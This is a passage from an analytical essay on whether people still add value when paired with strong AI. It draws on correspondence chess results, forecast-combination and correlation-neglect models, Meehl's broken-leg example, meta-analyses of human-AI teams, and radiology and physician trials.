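| 33rd | 2022–25 | 93% |
| 34th | 2024– | 100% of those finished by August 2026 |

Draws were becoming more common before engines could help much, so better human play explains part of the early rise. The steep increase after 2000 coincides with the spread of strong engines.

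Jon Edwards, an American, won the 32nd final. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, writes that a person used to add plans whose outcomes were too far ahead for the engine to calculate. In one earlier game, a published guide recommended castling, and engines did too because it kept White a pawn ahead. But the resulting ending was a draw, since Black could block the extra pawn. Edwards moved a rook instead, aiming for a different ending that he had worked out was winning, and he eventually won the game.

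Edwards tried a similar approach in the world final against Sergey Osipov. He had a four-step plan to lure one of Black's pawns down the board, then attack on the other side. The pawn had to advance three squares, and forcing the first advance took 37 moves. Forcing the second would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50. Edwards changed plans and drew on move 119. He still thought that long manoeuvres in fixed positions might be the main hope left for people, even though his best example of the method had ended in a draw.

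He won the title with two wins and 14 draws. One of the opponents he beat apparently made a clerical error when entering a move. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that the other seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, often in satisfactory positions, so neither win came from a better plan. The player who forfeited lost 13 of the event's 17 decisive games, and The Spectator counts only one of the other four as an ordinary win.

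The 33rd final had no ordinary wins. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, lists 126 draws and ten wins, all ten due to the sudden death of Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion. The ten players who gained those wins shared the title. In the 34th final, which has 15 players, 54% of the games (about 57 of 105) had finished by August 2026, "unfortunately all in draws", according to Tani's 2026 report of the same name. The unfinished games may be the harder-fought ones, and one of them could still produce a win.

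Edwards calls correspondence chess "the canary in the coal mine" and expects accounting, medicine, law and taxi driving to come under stress within a decade. He argues that most professions have tools like those of chess. He may be right about the tools, but the case of MYCIN shows that strong tools alone don't determine what happens to a profession.

### What an unbroken run of draws can hide

Players in a discussion on the chess site Lichess, *ELO rating*, disagree about what the draws mean. One cites the 33rd and 34th finals as evidence that people are no longer a competitive factor. The draws show that no team can gain an edge over the others, but people could still be contributing. Every team includes a person, and if each person improved the engine's play by the same amount, the improvements would cancel out.

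Chess itself may also limit the results that better play can achieve. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote in the nineteenth century that experts agreed the game should be a draw with proper play. Nobody has proved this, but strong engines' results fit it. If it is true, a player can make several slightly inferior moves and still draw. An engine alone would then get the same result as a human–engine team that plays better.

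If only the score matters, a human contribution that never changes the result is worth nothing. But that conclusion also requires evidence that the engine would draw without help. One of the Lichess players suggests testing this by entering an ICCF event, giving Stockfish three minutes per move and playing whatever it chooses. The player predicts a draw in every game, but knows nobody willing to make the effort.

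Detecting a human contribution hidden by the ceiling would take a match between an engine alone and the same engine with a person. Both sides would need equal hardware and time, and they would play from starting positions unbalanced enough for someone to win, playing each position twice with the colours reversed. The 2014 tournament pitted lone engines against teams but met none of these conditions, and engines have improved greatly since.

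Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulations to study the related question of whether a team can make use of a weaker partner's good moves. They paired Maia, a program trained to imitate human players rated about 1900, with Leela, which had learned only by playing itself. When the two disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish.

When the partners were similar in strength, Maia alone scored 0.40 per game and Leela alone scored 0.35. With a strong engine as manager, the team scored up to 0.50. With a network trained to recognize which partner to trust in a given position, without seeing their proposed moves, the team scored 0.54. The benefit shrank as the researchers paired Maia with stronger versions of Leela. Both kinds of manager still improved on Leela alone at the smallest of three mismatches in strength, but neither did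 at the two larger ones.

An "oracle" manager, which could simulate the opponent's replies, still benefited considerably from Maia's suggestions at every level. So the weaker partner sometimes had the better move, but no manager usable in a real game could identify enough of those moves. The oracle result probably overstates the value of Maia's judgement, since a manager that can foresee the opponent's replies would benefit from almost any second suggestion. Maia is also a poor substitute for a correspondence master with five days to think.

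Some players believe this time for thought matters. In a US Chess forum discussion, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, Alex Relyea argues that an engine plays little better after ten hours than after ten minutes, but a person can use the extra time to play better. On Lichess, another player calls human guidance "essential, especially in the opening", where the number of possible positions is greatest and engines can't calculate far enough ahead. The same player cites decisive games in the ICCF's lower stages as evidence that better play is still possible.

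A critic in the Lichess discussion checked one of those games. Black had recaptured with a knight when only the queen recapture was sound, a mistake worth about six pawns that even a weak engine detects immediately. The critic blamed a person for interfering with the engine. That mistake doesn't refute the claim about openings, which the 2014 results support to some extent. But players now share huge databases of computer-evaluated openings, so a person has fewer chances to find an opening idea that the opponent lacks.

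The ICCF is testing a scoring system meant to make small differences count again. Nickel (2025) puts draws at around 98% in many tournaments and describes a 13-player test event that began in November 2025 (*Not all draws are the same*). A win scores 5–0, a draw in which one side has extra material 3–1, and a draw with equal material 2–2. One reader objected that the side with less material sometimes has the better position, and that players would stop making sacrifices.

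Another ICCF test uses unbalanced openings like those in the Top Chess Engine Championship, a contest between engines alone. Its organisers look for positions in which White is about one pawn better, where a win and a draw are about equally likely. A participant quoted in a computer chess forum discussion, *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025), was glad to be in an event where most games wouldn't be drawn. Either change could help rank the teams, but to measure what the people contribute, the ICCF would also have to enter some engines without human partners.

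### Beyond the chessboard

*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reposts a comment in which the writer Gwern Branwen argued that in chess "the centaur era lasted barely a decade". It is hard to check when that era ended, because the tournaments that matched teams against engines stopped. Another commenter objected that little can be inferred about other human work from a game with limited options and full information. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had been happy to generalize from chess while teams were winning. That is a fair complaint about them, but it doesn't make it any safer to infer from chess that human-machine teams will lose their advantage in other work.

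In chess, the engine has the full position, so almost the only extra information a person has is about the opponent. Edwards, for example, chose his opening against Osipov partly because Osipov had handled it inaccurately before. A doctor who has examined a patient, by contrast, may know much that was never entered into the program. Chess also has fixed rules, and every game ends in a result that an engine can learn from. Other fields can lack both. Digital Equipment Corporation had to keep rewriting XCON's rules because the company's products changed, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

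People may also stay in correspondence chess because they enjoy it, whether or not they improve the moves. The preliminaries of the world championship drew 221 players in 2026, up from 180 the year before. Employers have no such reason to keep somebody on. A correspondence player who enters the wrong move also loses only a game, whereas a mistake in medicine or lending can harm a patient or borrower, who may have grounds to demand an explanation.

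## Theory: when a human partner's judgement deserves no weight

The chess results leave open whether a person can still improve on a much stronger machine. For numerical forecasts, a simple formula gives the weight the weaker partner deserves. Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using each set's past errors to choose the weights, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone. Clemen (1989) reports in *Combining forecasts* that most forecasters considered Bates and Granger's paper and Reid's work from the same years to be the seminal works in the field.

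The same formula applies whether the forecasts come from people or models. *Combination of Forecasts*, a set of teaching notes that derives it step by step, uses the example of a company with one sales forecast from a statistical model and another from its regional managers.

### The weight formula

Suppose a mortgage lender wants to know what a house would sell for. An appraiser estimates *h*, a program estimates *m*, and the lender uses *wh* + (1 − *w*)*m*. Both estimates are unbiased, so neither is too high or too low on average. Let s_H be the spread (standard deviation) of the appraiser's errors, s_A the spread of the program's errors, and r the correlation between the two. The variance of the combined error is then

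w²s_H² + (1 − w)²s_A² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_H·s_A

and the weight that minimises it is

w = (s_A² − r·s_H·s_A) / (s_H² + s_A² − 2r·s_H·s_A).

This weight is zero when s_A/s_H = r. An appraiser who is less accurate than the program is therefore still useful until the program's spread, as a fraction of the appraiser's, falls to the error correlation.

Writing the combined estimate as *m* + *w*(*h* − *m*), the program's figure plus some fraction of the disagreement, shows why. The disagreement helps only if it predicts the program's error, and at s_A/s_H = r it doesn't. If the appraiser's figure is $6,000 higher, the lender learns nothing about whether the program's is too low.

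The table takes s_H = 10 and s_A = 5, in thousands of dollars.

| Error correlation | Appraiser's best weight | Combined spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 4.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 4.78 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 4.97 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 4.47 |

The appraiser's weight is negative in the last row because, at a correlation of 0.8, the appraiser tends to repeat the program's mistakes in exaggerated form. The lender should therefore adjust the program's estimate away from the appraiser's. If the program estimates $300,000 and the appraiser $306,000, the best estimate is $298,000. Few lenders would pay an appraiser for this purpose, and a lender who won't use a negative weight should choose zero.

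With independent errors (r = 0), the best weight for the appraiser's estimate is s_A²/(s_H² + s_A²), which shrinks as the program improves but never reaches zero. If the program's spread fell from 5 to 1, the appraiser would deserve a weight of about 0.01 and would reduce the spread from 1 to 0.995. With any fixed positive correlation, the weight reaches zero once the program is good enough. At r = 0.2, this happens when the program's spread falls to 2. However, the correlation may change as the program improves, so today's figures are not enough to predict when the appraiser will become redundant.

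*Combination of Forecasts* gives the general result that the best mixture is never worse than the better of the two forecasts. That result ignores the cost of the second forecast. At r = 0.2, the appraiser cuts the spread from $5,000 to about $4,780 and the mean squared error by about 9%. If each visit costs $400, consulting the appraiser is worthwhile only if this small improvement saves the lender more than $400 a house. On a loan far below the value of the house, it probably isn't worthwhile, even though the appraiser's judgement deserves some weight.

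The lender must also estimate the weight from past sales, and can easily get it wrong. At r = 0.2, any weight above 0.29 gives a worse result than the program alone. The lender needs about 43 houses with known sale prices to distinguish a true weight of 0.14 from zero by the usual test of two standard errors. For a true weight of 0.06 it needs about 340, and the supplier may have replaced the program before the lender has collected that many.

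Forecasters call this difficulty the forecast combination puzzle. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) notes that Bates and Granger's optimal weights perform poorly in practice, where simple combinations often beat sophisticated ones. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, points out that if errors in estimating the optimal weights can outweigh the gains from using them, those gains must be small. But a simple average can be worse than the stronger partner alone when the other is much weaker. In the house example, equal weights at r = 0.2 give a spread of 6.02, compared with 5 for the program alone. Averaging would help only if the appraiser's own spread were below about 7.7.

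### When the person does the combining

Organisations often skip the formula and show the program's answer to a person, who then decides. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this arrangement in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*.

They start with the marginal value of the AI's information, which is how much it could reduce the expected loss of someone who already had the person's information and used both perfectly. This can differ greatly from the AI's value on its own. In one of their examples, a disease affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy, and they err independently. After one flag, the chance of disease is only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. After both, it is 83.1%. Conversely, an AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert may be very accurate and still add almost nothing.

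From this value the model subtracts a penalty for misuse, which measures how far the person's decisions fall short of the best use of the same information:

improvement over the person alone = marginal value of the AI's information − misuse penalty.

The equation holds for squared error and a related family of loss measures. If the penalty is larger than the value, an informative AI makes the person's decisions worse.

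To work out when this happens, Amin and colleagues treat evidence as a pool of small, equally informative cues, of which the person has some and the AI has some. Information overlap (λ) is the share of the AI's cues that the person also has.

Cues also explain when the weight formula gives zero. Suppose the appraiser has 10 cues and the program has 40. Spread is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cues, so the appraiser's spread is twice the program's, as in the table. If they share four cues, the error correlation is 0.2. If the program has all ten of the appraiser's cues, the correlation is 0.5 and the appraiser's weight is zero. A person who merely averages their cues therefore deserves no weight exactly when the machine already has all of those cues. Overlap, the share of the machine's cues that the person also has, is only 0.25 at that point, so low overlap alone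 doesn't mean that the person's judgement would improve the machine's estimate.

Exchanging only final estimates also loses some information. With four cues in common, the best combination of the two estimates has a spread of 4.78, but pooling all 46 distinct cues would reduce it to 4.66. The impossibility result in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) accordingly covers only rules that combine answers and confidence levels, not discussions that produce an answer neither partner had at the start.

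### Correlation neglect

Amin and colleagues then assume that people misuse the AI's output through correlation neglect, which means treating it as independent evidence even though it shares some cues with their own judgement. For instance, an appraiser and a program might both rely on the recent sale of the house next door. The program's high estimate then seems to confirm the appraiser's, and the appraiser counts the sale twice. The assumption has some support, including an experiment in which radiologists double-counted evidence in this way.

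The model measures information by precision, which is one divided by the variance. Let τ_0 be the precision of what everybody knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's information and τ_A that of the AI's. The expected squared error is 1/(τ_0 + τ_H) for the person alone and 1/(τ_0 + τ_A) for the AI alone. For a person who uses the AI but neglects the overlap, it is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A.

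The first term would be the whole error if the two sources were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap. The next table uses an overlap of 0.67 and sets τ_0 and τ_H to 1. Its last column gives the benchmark of a person who combines the information perfectly.

| Precision of the AI | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, neglecting overlap | Person with AI, combining perfectly |
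|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.511 | 0.492 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

In the first row, the AI is weak, and a person who neglects overlap does worse with it than alone. In the second row, the AI is as good as the person, and the pair does better than either alone. By the third row, the AI does better alone than with this person.

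Two thresholds separate these regimes. Augmentation, in which the AI helps the person, begins when τ_A exceeds (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1). Below an overlap of one half this number is negative, so even a very weak AI helps. Automation, in which the AI alone beats the pair, begins when τ_A exceeds

[τ_H − 2λτ_0 + √((τ_H − 2λτ_0)² + 8λτ_H(τ_0 + τ_H))] / 4λ

unless overlap is so high that the pair is never the best choice. With τ_0 and τ_H still equal to 1, Amin and colleagues' model gives three patterns as the AI improves:

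- **Low overlap (below 0.5).** The pair does best at first, and later the AI alone does. At an overlap of 0.45 the change comes when the AI's information is 1.55 times as precise as the person's.
- **Medium overlap (0.5 to 0.75).** A weak AI does harm, so the person should work alone. The pair then does best for a while, until the AI alone overtakes it. At an overlap of 0.67 the pair leads only while the AI's precision is between 0.68 and 1.10.
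- **High overlap (above 0.75).** The pair never does best. The person should decide alone until the AI is equally good, and then the AI should decide alone.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" if AI keeps improving and people's use of it doesn't. In their model this is true for any overlap above zero, but it can take a long time. At an overlap of 0.05, the AI's information must first become nearly 11 times as precise as the person's.

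The perfect combiner in the last column never does worse than either partner. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a later paper by the same team (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), states that such a person always adds value unless the AI's evidence already contains all of theirs. Even when the AI lacks some of the person's evidence, the person may add very little. In the table's third row, perfect use of the person's information lowers the error only from 0.417 to 0.415.

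The benchmark also suggests an alternative to both the pair and the AI alone. If the problem is that people combine information badly, an organisation can ask the person for an estimate and use a formula to combine it with the program's. The person then contributes to the decision without making it. This requires records of how the person and the program err on the same cases. Amin and colleagues cite a result by Peng and others showing that, without such joint information, a combination can't reliably beat both partners except under restrictive conditions.

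### Yes-or-no decisions and changing overlap

Squared error suits house prices better than decisions to approve or refuse. Double counting makes people overconfident, and squared error penalises that even when they lean the right way. In a yes-or-no decision, only the option they choose matters. Kong and colleagues rework the model for such decisions and find the same three regimes, but the pair can still be the best option at higher overlap. At an overlap of 0.85, where the pair was never best in the earlier example, it is now best when the AI is between about 0.70 and 1.12 times as capable as the person, even if the person fully neglects correlation. The pair's range disappears only when overlap reaches 1. Automation therefore still wins eventually under either measure, but the direct jump from person to machine depends partly on using squared error.

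Kong and colleagues also add trust, the weight a person gives the AI relative to the weight they should give it. When people trust the AI too little, they avoid double counting a weak AI's evidence, but they also waste a strong AI's information, which brings automation sooner.

They tested the model on ChatBench, a study in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with one of two AI models. Help from an AI raised the workers' accuracy from 61% to 82%. Workers using GPT-4o, released in 2024, reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. The workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and the data ruled out complete correlation neglect. So the pair scored lower than the AI alone, as the theory allows, but mainly because the workers trusted the AI too little.

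A simulated rule with better-calibrated trust raised the GPT-4o pair to 87.7%, still slightly below the AI alone. For the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the rule using only two numbers, while the workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning. Being able to judge the reasoning helps less when the AI is seldom wrong.

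Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends more on the field than on the AI. If an AI draws cues at random from a fixed pool, and the person knows 30% of that pool, overlap stays near 30% however many cues the AI collects. In the ChatBench results, Kong and colleagues found large differences between subjects, with an overlap of about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and almost none in moral reasoning. But overlap also differed between the two AI models, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, so it does not depend on the field alone.

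Amin and colleagues accept that overlap can change when people work differently or when the AI gains access to new kinds of data. The new data matters more for whether people keep a role, because it may include facts that only the person used to know.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of such a fact in 1954, which Recht (2025) retells in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. A statistical table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg. A person who knows about the leg will predict that he stays at home, but the table has no data on broken legs.

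People often use the example to defend human judgement, although Meehl himself thought that formulas usually predicted better. Recht explains why formulas are hard to beat on the same data. Anyone who has only that data must make the same prediction for all cases with identical data. If a fraction *q* of those cases has the outcome, and the score is average squared error, the best prediction is *q*. An expert can match that number but can't improve on it. Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, use the name "Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling" for the corresponding empirical claim that, in problems of social prediction, formulas predict at least as reliably as human experts who have the same evidence.

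In practice nobody knows *q* in advance, and a formula based on too few or outdated cases can be badly wrong. But if the formula is good, any advantage the expert has must come from facts the formula leaves out, such as the broken leg.

Meehl didn't deny that people notice such facts, but he replied that somebody should count how often they are right when they claim an exception. Suppose that in 1,000 predictions a person overrules the table 25 times. Five are real broken legs, and the person is right about all of them. The other 20 are exceptions that turn out not to matter, and the table would have been right about 18 of those. The person has corrected seven predictions and spoiled 18, making the results worse overall despite spotting every broken leg. An organisation that kept this count could let staff overrule the program only for the kinds of exception where doing so had improved the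 results.

Sensors and records weaken the example in a different way. A hospital record would reveal the broken leg to a program, and so might a phone that had counted no steps all week. Each fact the program receives brings the weight that the person's judgement deserves closer to zero. Recht notes that Meehl, writing in 1986, described computers as barely able to recognise printed characters, whereas language models can now process detailed electronic health records. Rare events used to be a further obstacle, because a table needs many past cases before it can include a factor. A language model has learned from text how a broken leg affects a person's plans, so it doesn't need data on other professors who broke a leg.

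The person's advantage lasts longest where relevant facts are not recorded. An appraiser, for example, may smell damp that no camera has picked up. Even then, the organisation may need the person only to observe, as MYCIN relied on doctors to examine the patients. If the appraiser reports the damp and a program calculates its effect on the price, the appraiser's own estimate can have zero weight, even though the visit takes as long as before.

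### Goals that the score leaves out

The models also assume that everybody wants the same thing. Amin and colleagues use one loss function to judge the person, the AI and the pair. Recht objects that the choice of score largely settles which procedure will win, which he calls "metrical determinism". He argues that family doctors and trial judges often consider benefits that the score omits, and that the people affected care more about their own case than about the average.

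This is a good reason to separate predictions from decisions. A judge's forecast of whether a prisoner will reoffend may deserve no weight beside a formula's, but the judge's view of how much risk justifies another year in prison still matters. However, the freedom to make such judgements also allowed a Dutch official to refuse a grant to a student who had arrived by car. Recht himself notes that Ernest Burgess, who built a parole formula in the 1920s, hoped it would make decisions fairer and less political. An organisation can also write some of its goals into the rules, as Freddie Mac did when it set its tolerance for risk. People then choose the goals for the whole system and need to handle a single case only when it raises something the rules don't cover.

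### Whether synergy is the right test

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue that researchers expect too much of synergy. A pair can achieve it and still be bad at the task, because two poor forecasters may be only slightly better together. Nobody can measure synergy until the true answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide what to do with a current patient. A pair can also show synergy on average but get worse results for some groups of people, and the usual definition ignores how much time and effort the gain took.

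Ferrario and colleagues base their alternative on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A patient or regulator should ask whether the person and the AI together form such a process. Evidence that they do includes past synergy, sound validation, staff who know when to override the AI, monitoring after updates, and clear responsibility for the outcome. Synergy is not sufficient for reliability, and Ferrario and colleagues use a simple case to show that it isn't necessary either. If an AI never makes a mistake, no human-AI pair can outperform it, but a person who always defers to it is still part of a reliable process.

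Ferrario and colleagues are right that synergy is too narrow a test of whether to trust a result. But their example of the perfect AI gives no reason to keep the person, since the AI alone would be just as reliable and would cost less. They also want researchers to count the cost of the interaction. Most of their other evidence concerns validation, monitoring and responsibility, which people can handle for the system as a whole without deciding each case. When the choice is between a human-AI pair and the AI alone, synergy remains a useful test of what the person adds to accuracy, provided the comparison includes the cost of that person's time.

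## Controlled experiments on people, AI and the two together

The models in the previous section predict that a person can improve on a strong machine only in a limited range of conditions. To see what happens in practice, researchers give the same task to people, to a machine, and to people using the machine, then compare the scores.

Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones in 1954, long before modern AI. In 2000 Grove and colleagues pooled the studies that followed and found that formulas usually did as well as clinicians or better. Most of those studies tested clinicians against the formula instead of letting them use it. Collins writes in *Human-AI collaboration* that when people do use a good algorithm, they commonly improve but still do worse than the algorithm would alone. In one of his examples, recruiters with a good AI intervened so often that its accuracy fell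 from 85% to 74%.

### Two meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the pair. *AutoAnalysis*, a second analysis published by the same researchers in October 2026, covers only generative AI and draws almost entirely on different studies.

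Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, which puts results from different tasks on one scale. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a slight correction for small samples. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means that the pairs averaged 2.3 points less than whatever the researchers compared them with.

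| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 (1,955 results) |
| Pair compared with the better of person and AI | −0.23 (370 results) | −0.35 (171 results) |

Both analyses therefore found augmentation on average, but no synergy. The larger loss in 2026 doesn't show that pairs have become worse, because the tasks differ and the margins of error overlap. The 2026 figure also shrinks to −0.20 when eight unusual experiments are excluded. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, included a score for the AI alone. The rest show that AI helped people, but an organisation can't use them to decide whether it needs the people.

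The 2026 analysis itself relied on AI agents to search the literature, screen 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extract the numbers. The researchers wrote the protocol, checked samples of 30 papers at each step, and took responsibility for the conclusions. They gave up most of the case-level role in reviewing papers but kept the system-level one. An auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. It found no wrong averages, spreads or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these checks were small and that different models can make similar errors.

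### When people add something

The averages combine very different results. In the 2024 analysis, when people chose from fixed options, pairs did worse than the better partner alone (−0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (+0.19) but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The relative strength of the partners mattered more. Pairs beat both partners when the person alone was better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

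Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a single study that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

When people used AI to detect fake hotel reviews, they were 14 points more accurate than people working alone, but less accurate than the AI alone. When classifying images of birds, people and AI together made about half as many mistakes as people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This judgement could easily determine the result, because the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they analysed.

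Arithmetic probably contributes too. As in the broken-leg example, people must correct more answers than they spoil. An AI with 73% accuracy makes 27 mistakes in 100 cases. People who catch a third of those improve on the AI if they spoil fewer than nine of its 73 right answers, or about 12%. If the AI's accuracy is 95%, people who catch a third of its mistakes must spoil fewer than 2% of its right answers. So even if people notice errors as well as ever, they need to be far more selective about when they intervene.

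In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive formal conditions for synergy from such counts of corrected and spoiled answers. They apply these conditions to seven clinical studies and find that synergy can persist despite automation bias, provided the person and the AI don't tend to make the same errors. They also describe a "dominance trap", in which people paired with a much stronger AI stop correcting even the errors they could have caught.

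Synergy still occurs in some recent experiments. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested people who decided how much stock to order. A standard formula proposed an order, a language model revised it, and a person made the final choice. This arrangement scored 0.534 on the study's performance measure. The better of the two simpler arrangements, in which either the person or the language model worked with the formula, scored 0.484. The gain of about 10%, averaged over three patterns of demand, is for the group as a whole, so some participants may not have improved on the language model.

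The 2026 meta-analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. In 2024 only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, too few to support a conclusion. The newer evidence is stronger but still exploratory, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. Tasks that are easy to divide may also suit human-AI pairs for other reasons.

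### Radiologists with AI predictions

Radiology is a good test of partnership because the person and the machine have different information. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospitals. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had learned from about 250,000 X-rays but had no access to the histories.

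Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers averaged the opinions of five experienced chest radiologists and treated the result as correct. This standard is questionable because an AI that noticed something all five had missed would be marked down. The five specialists also saw the clinical histories, which made the test harder for the AI. But the main results held when the researchers defined the correct answer in other ways.

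By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates didn't improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. Because the radiologists also had useful information that the AI lacked, a pair should have done well. The researchers calculated that the best possible combination of the AI's estimates and the radiologists' would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

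Seeing the AI's estimates reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%. This helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out. The radiologists also took about 4% longer. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to correlation neglect. They also found that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own opinion. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports the same underweighting in a separate experiment, where the AI gave a recommendation instead of a probability.

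Agarwal and colleagues then worked out how a hospital should allocate its cases. Once the AI has produced its estimate, the hospital can accept it or send the X-ray to a radiologist, with or without the estimate. The best choice depends on the cost of a radiologist's time, about $10 per patient, and the cost of missing a disease. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis is costly enough, radiologists should read 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's estimate.

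Even where errors were very expensive, the best policy removed radiologists from about half of the cases and kept them in the other half, where the AI was uncertain and they did better. The calculation depends on how these radiologists used this AI, which is based on a method published in 2019. If they had combined the information correctly, the best policy would have sent many more cases to a radiologist and the AI together. A more accurate AI would presumably take over more of the cases that now go to radiologists alone.

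### Physicians with a chatbot

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller trial of a chatbot that doctors could question. The participants were 50 American physicians, recruited in late 2023. All could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4, then a leading language model. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they proposed three diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely, and suggested next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the chatbot.

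The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the cases.

That last figure attracted much attention, but it is the weakest part of the trial. It comes from three attempts at six cases, and the confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over physicians working without it runs from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had refined their instructions to the model in advance, whereas the physicians wrote their own. The scoring scheme rewards complete lists of findings, which may also favour the model because it writes quickly and the physicians had only about ten minutes per case. As in the test of MYCIN, clinicians had already examined the patients and summarised the facts. Goh and colleagues warned against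 interpreting the result as support for diagnosis without a physician.

The trial also doesn't explain why the physicians gained so little from a model that scored so well. They may have asked the model poor questions or rejected correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

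Much of the same team had a better result when the task was deciding how to manage a patient's care (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*). According to a later review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, 92 physicians assessed five cases each, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so some of the gain may have come from the extra thought. Management decisions involve weighing several defensible options. A second opinion may help a doctor more with that than with naming a disease, but two trials with different cases and scoring schemes can't establish this.

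### Time to learn

Many of these experiments gave people little chance to get good at working with the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Only ten papers included such feedback, without which people can hardly learn which of the AI's answers to trust.

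| Conditions in the experiment | Pair compared with the better partner (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The pattern fits the argument, especially for explanations, which may do no more than persuade people who can't check them against results. But both positive estimates are compatible with zero, and the last row is based on only 24 results. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

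In three studies with records of each answer, Berger and colleagues found that participants moved towards a better AI over time when they had informative signals to learn from. Someone who learns to defer to a better AI stops lowering the pair's accuracy, but the pair then only matches the AI. Keeping a person improves accuracy only if that person learns to recognise the AI's mistakes. Many jobs lack the feedback needed to learn this. A radiologist may never find out whether a faint shadow was disease, so experiments with immediate feedback could overstate how much people learn on the job.

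The way people work with an AI system in actual use can keep changing for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists after they began using an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. Among those most inclined to disagree with it, the rate of disagreement fell from about 65% at the start to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth. A single session would have missed most of this change. The rates alone don't show whether the radiologists became more accurate.

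### Tools built to collaborate

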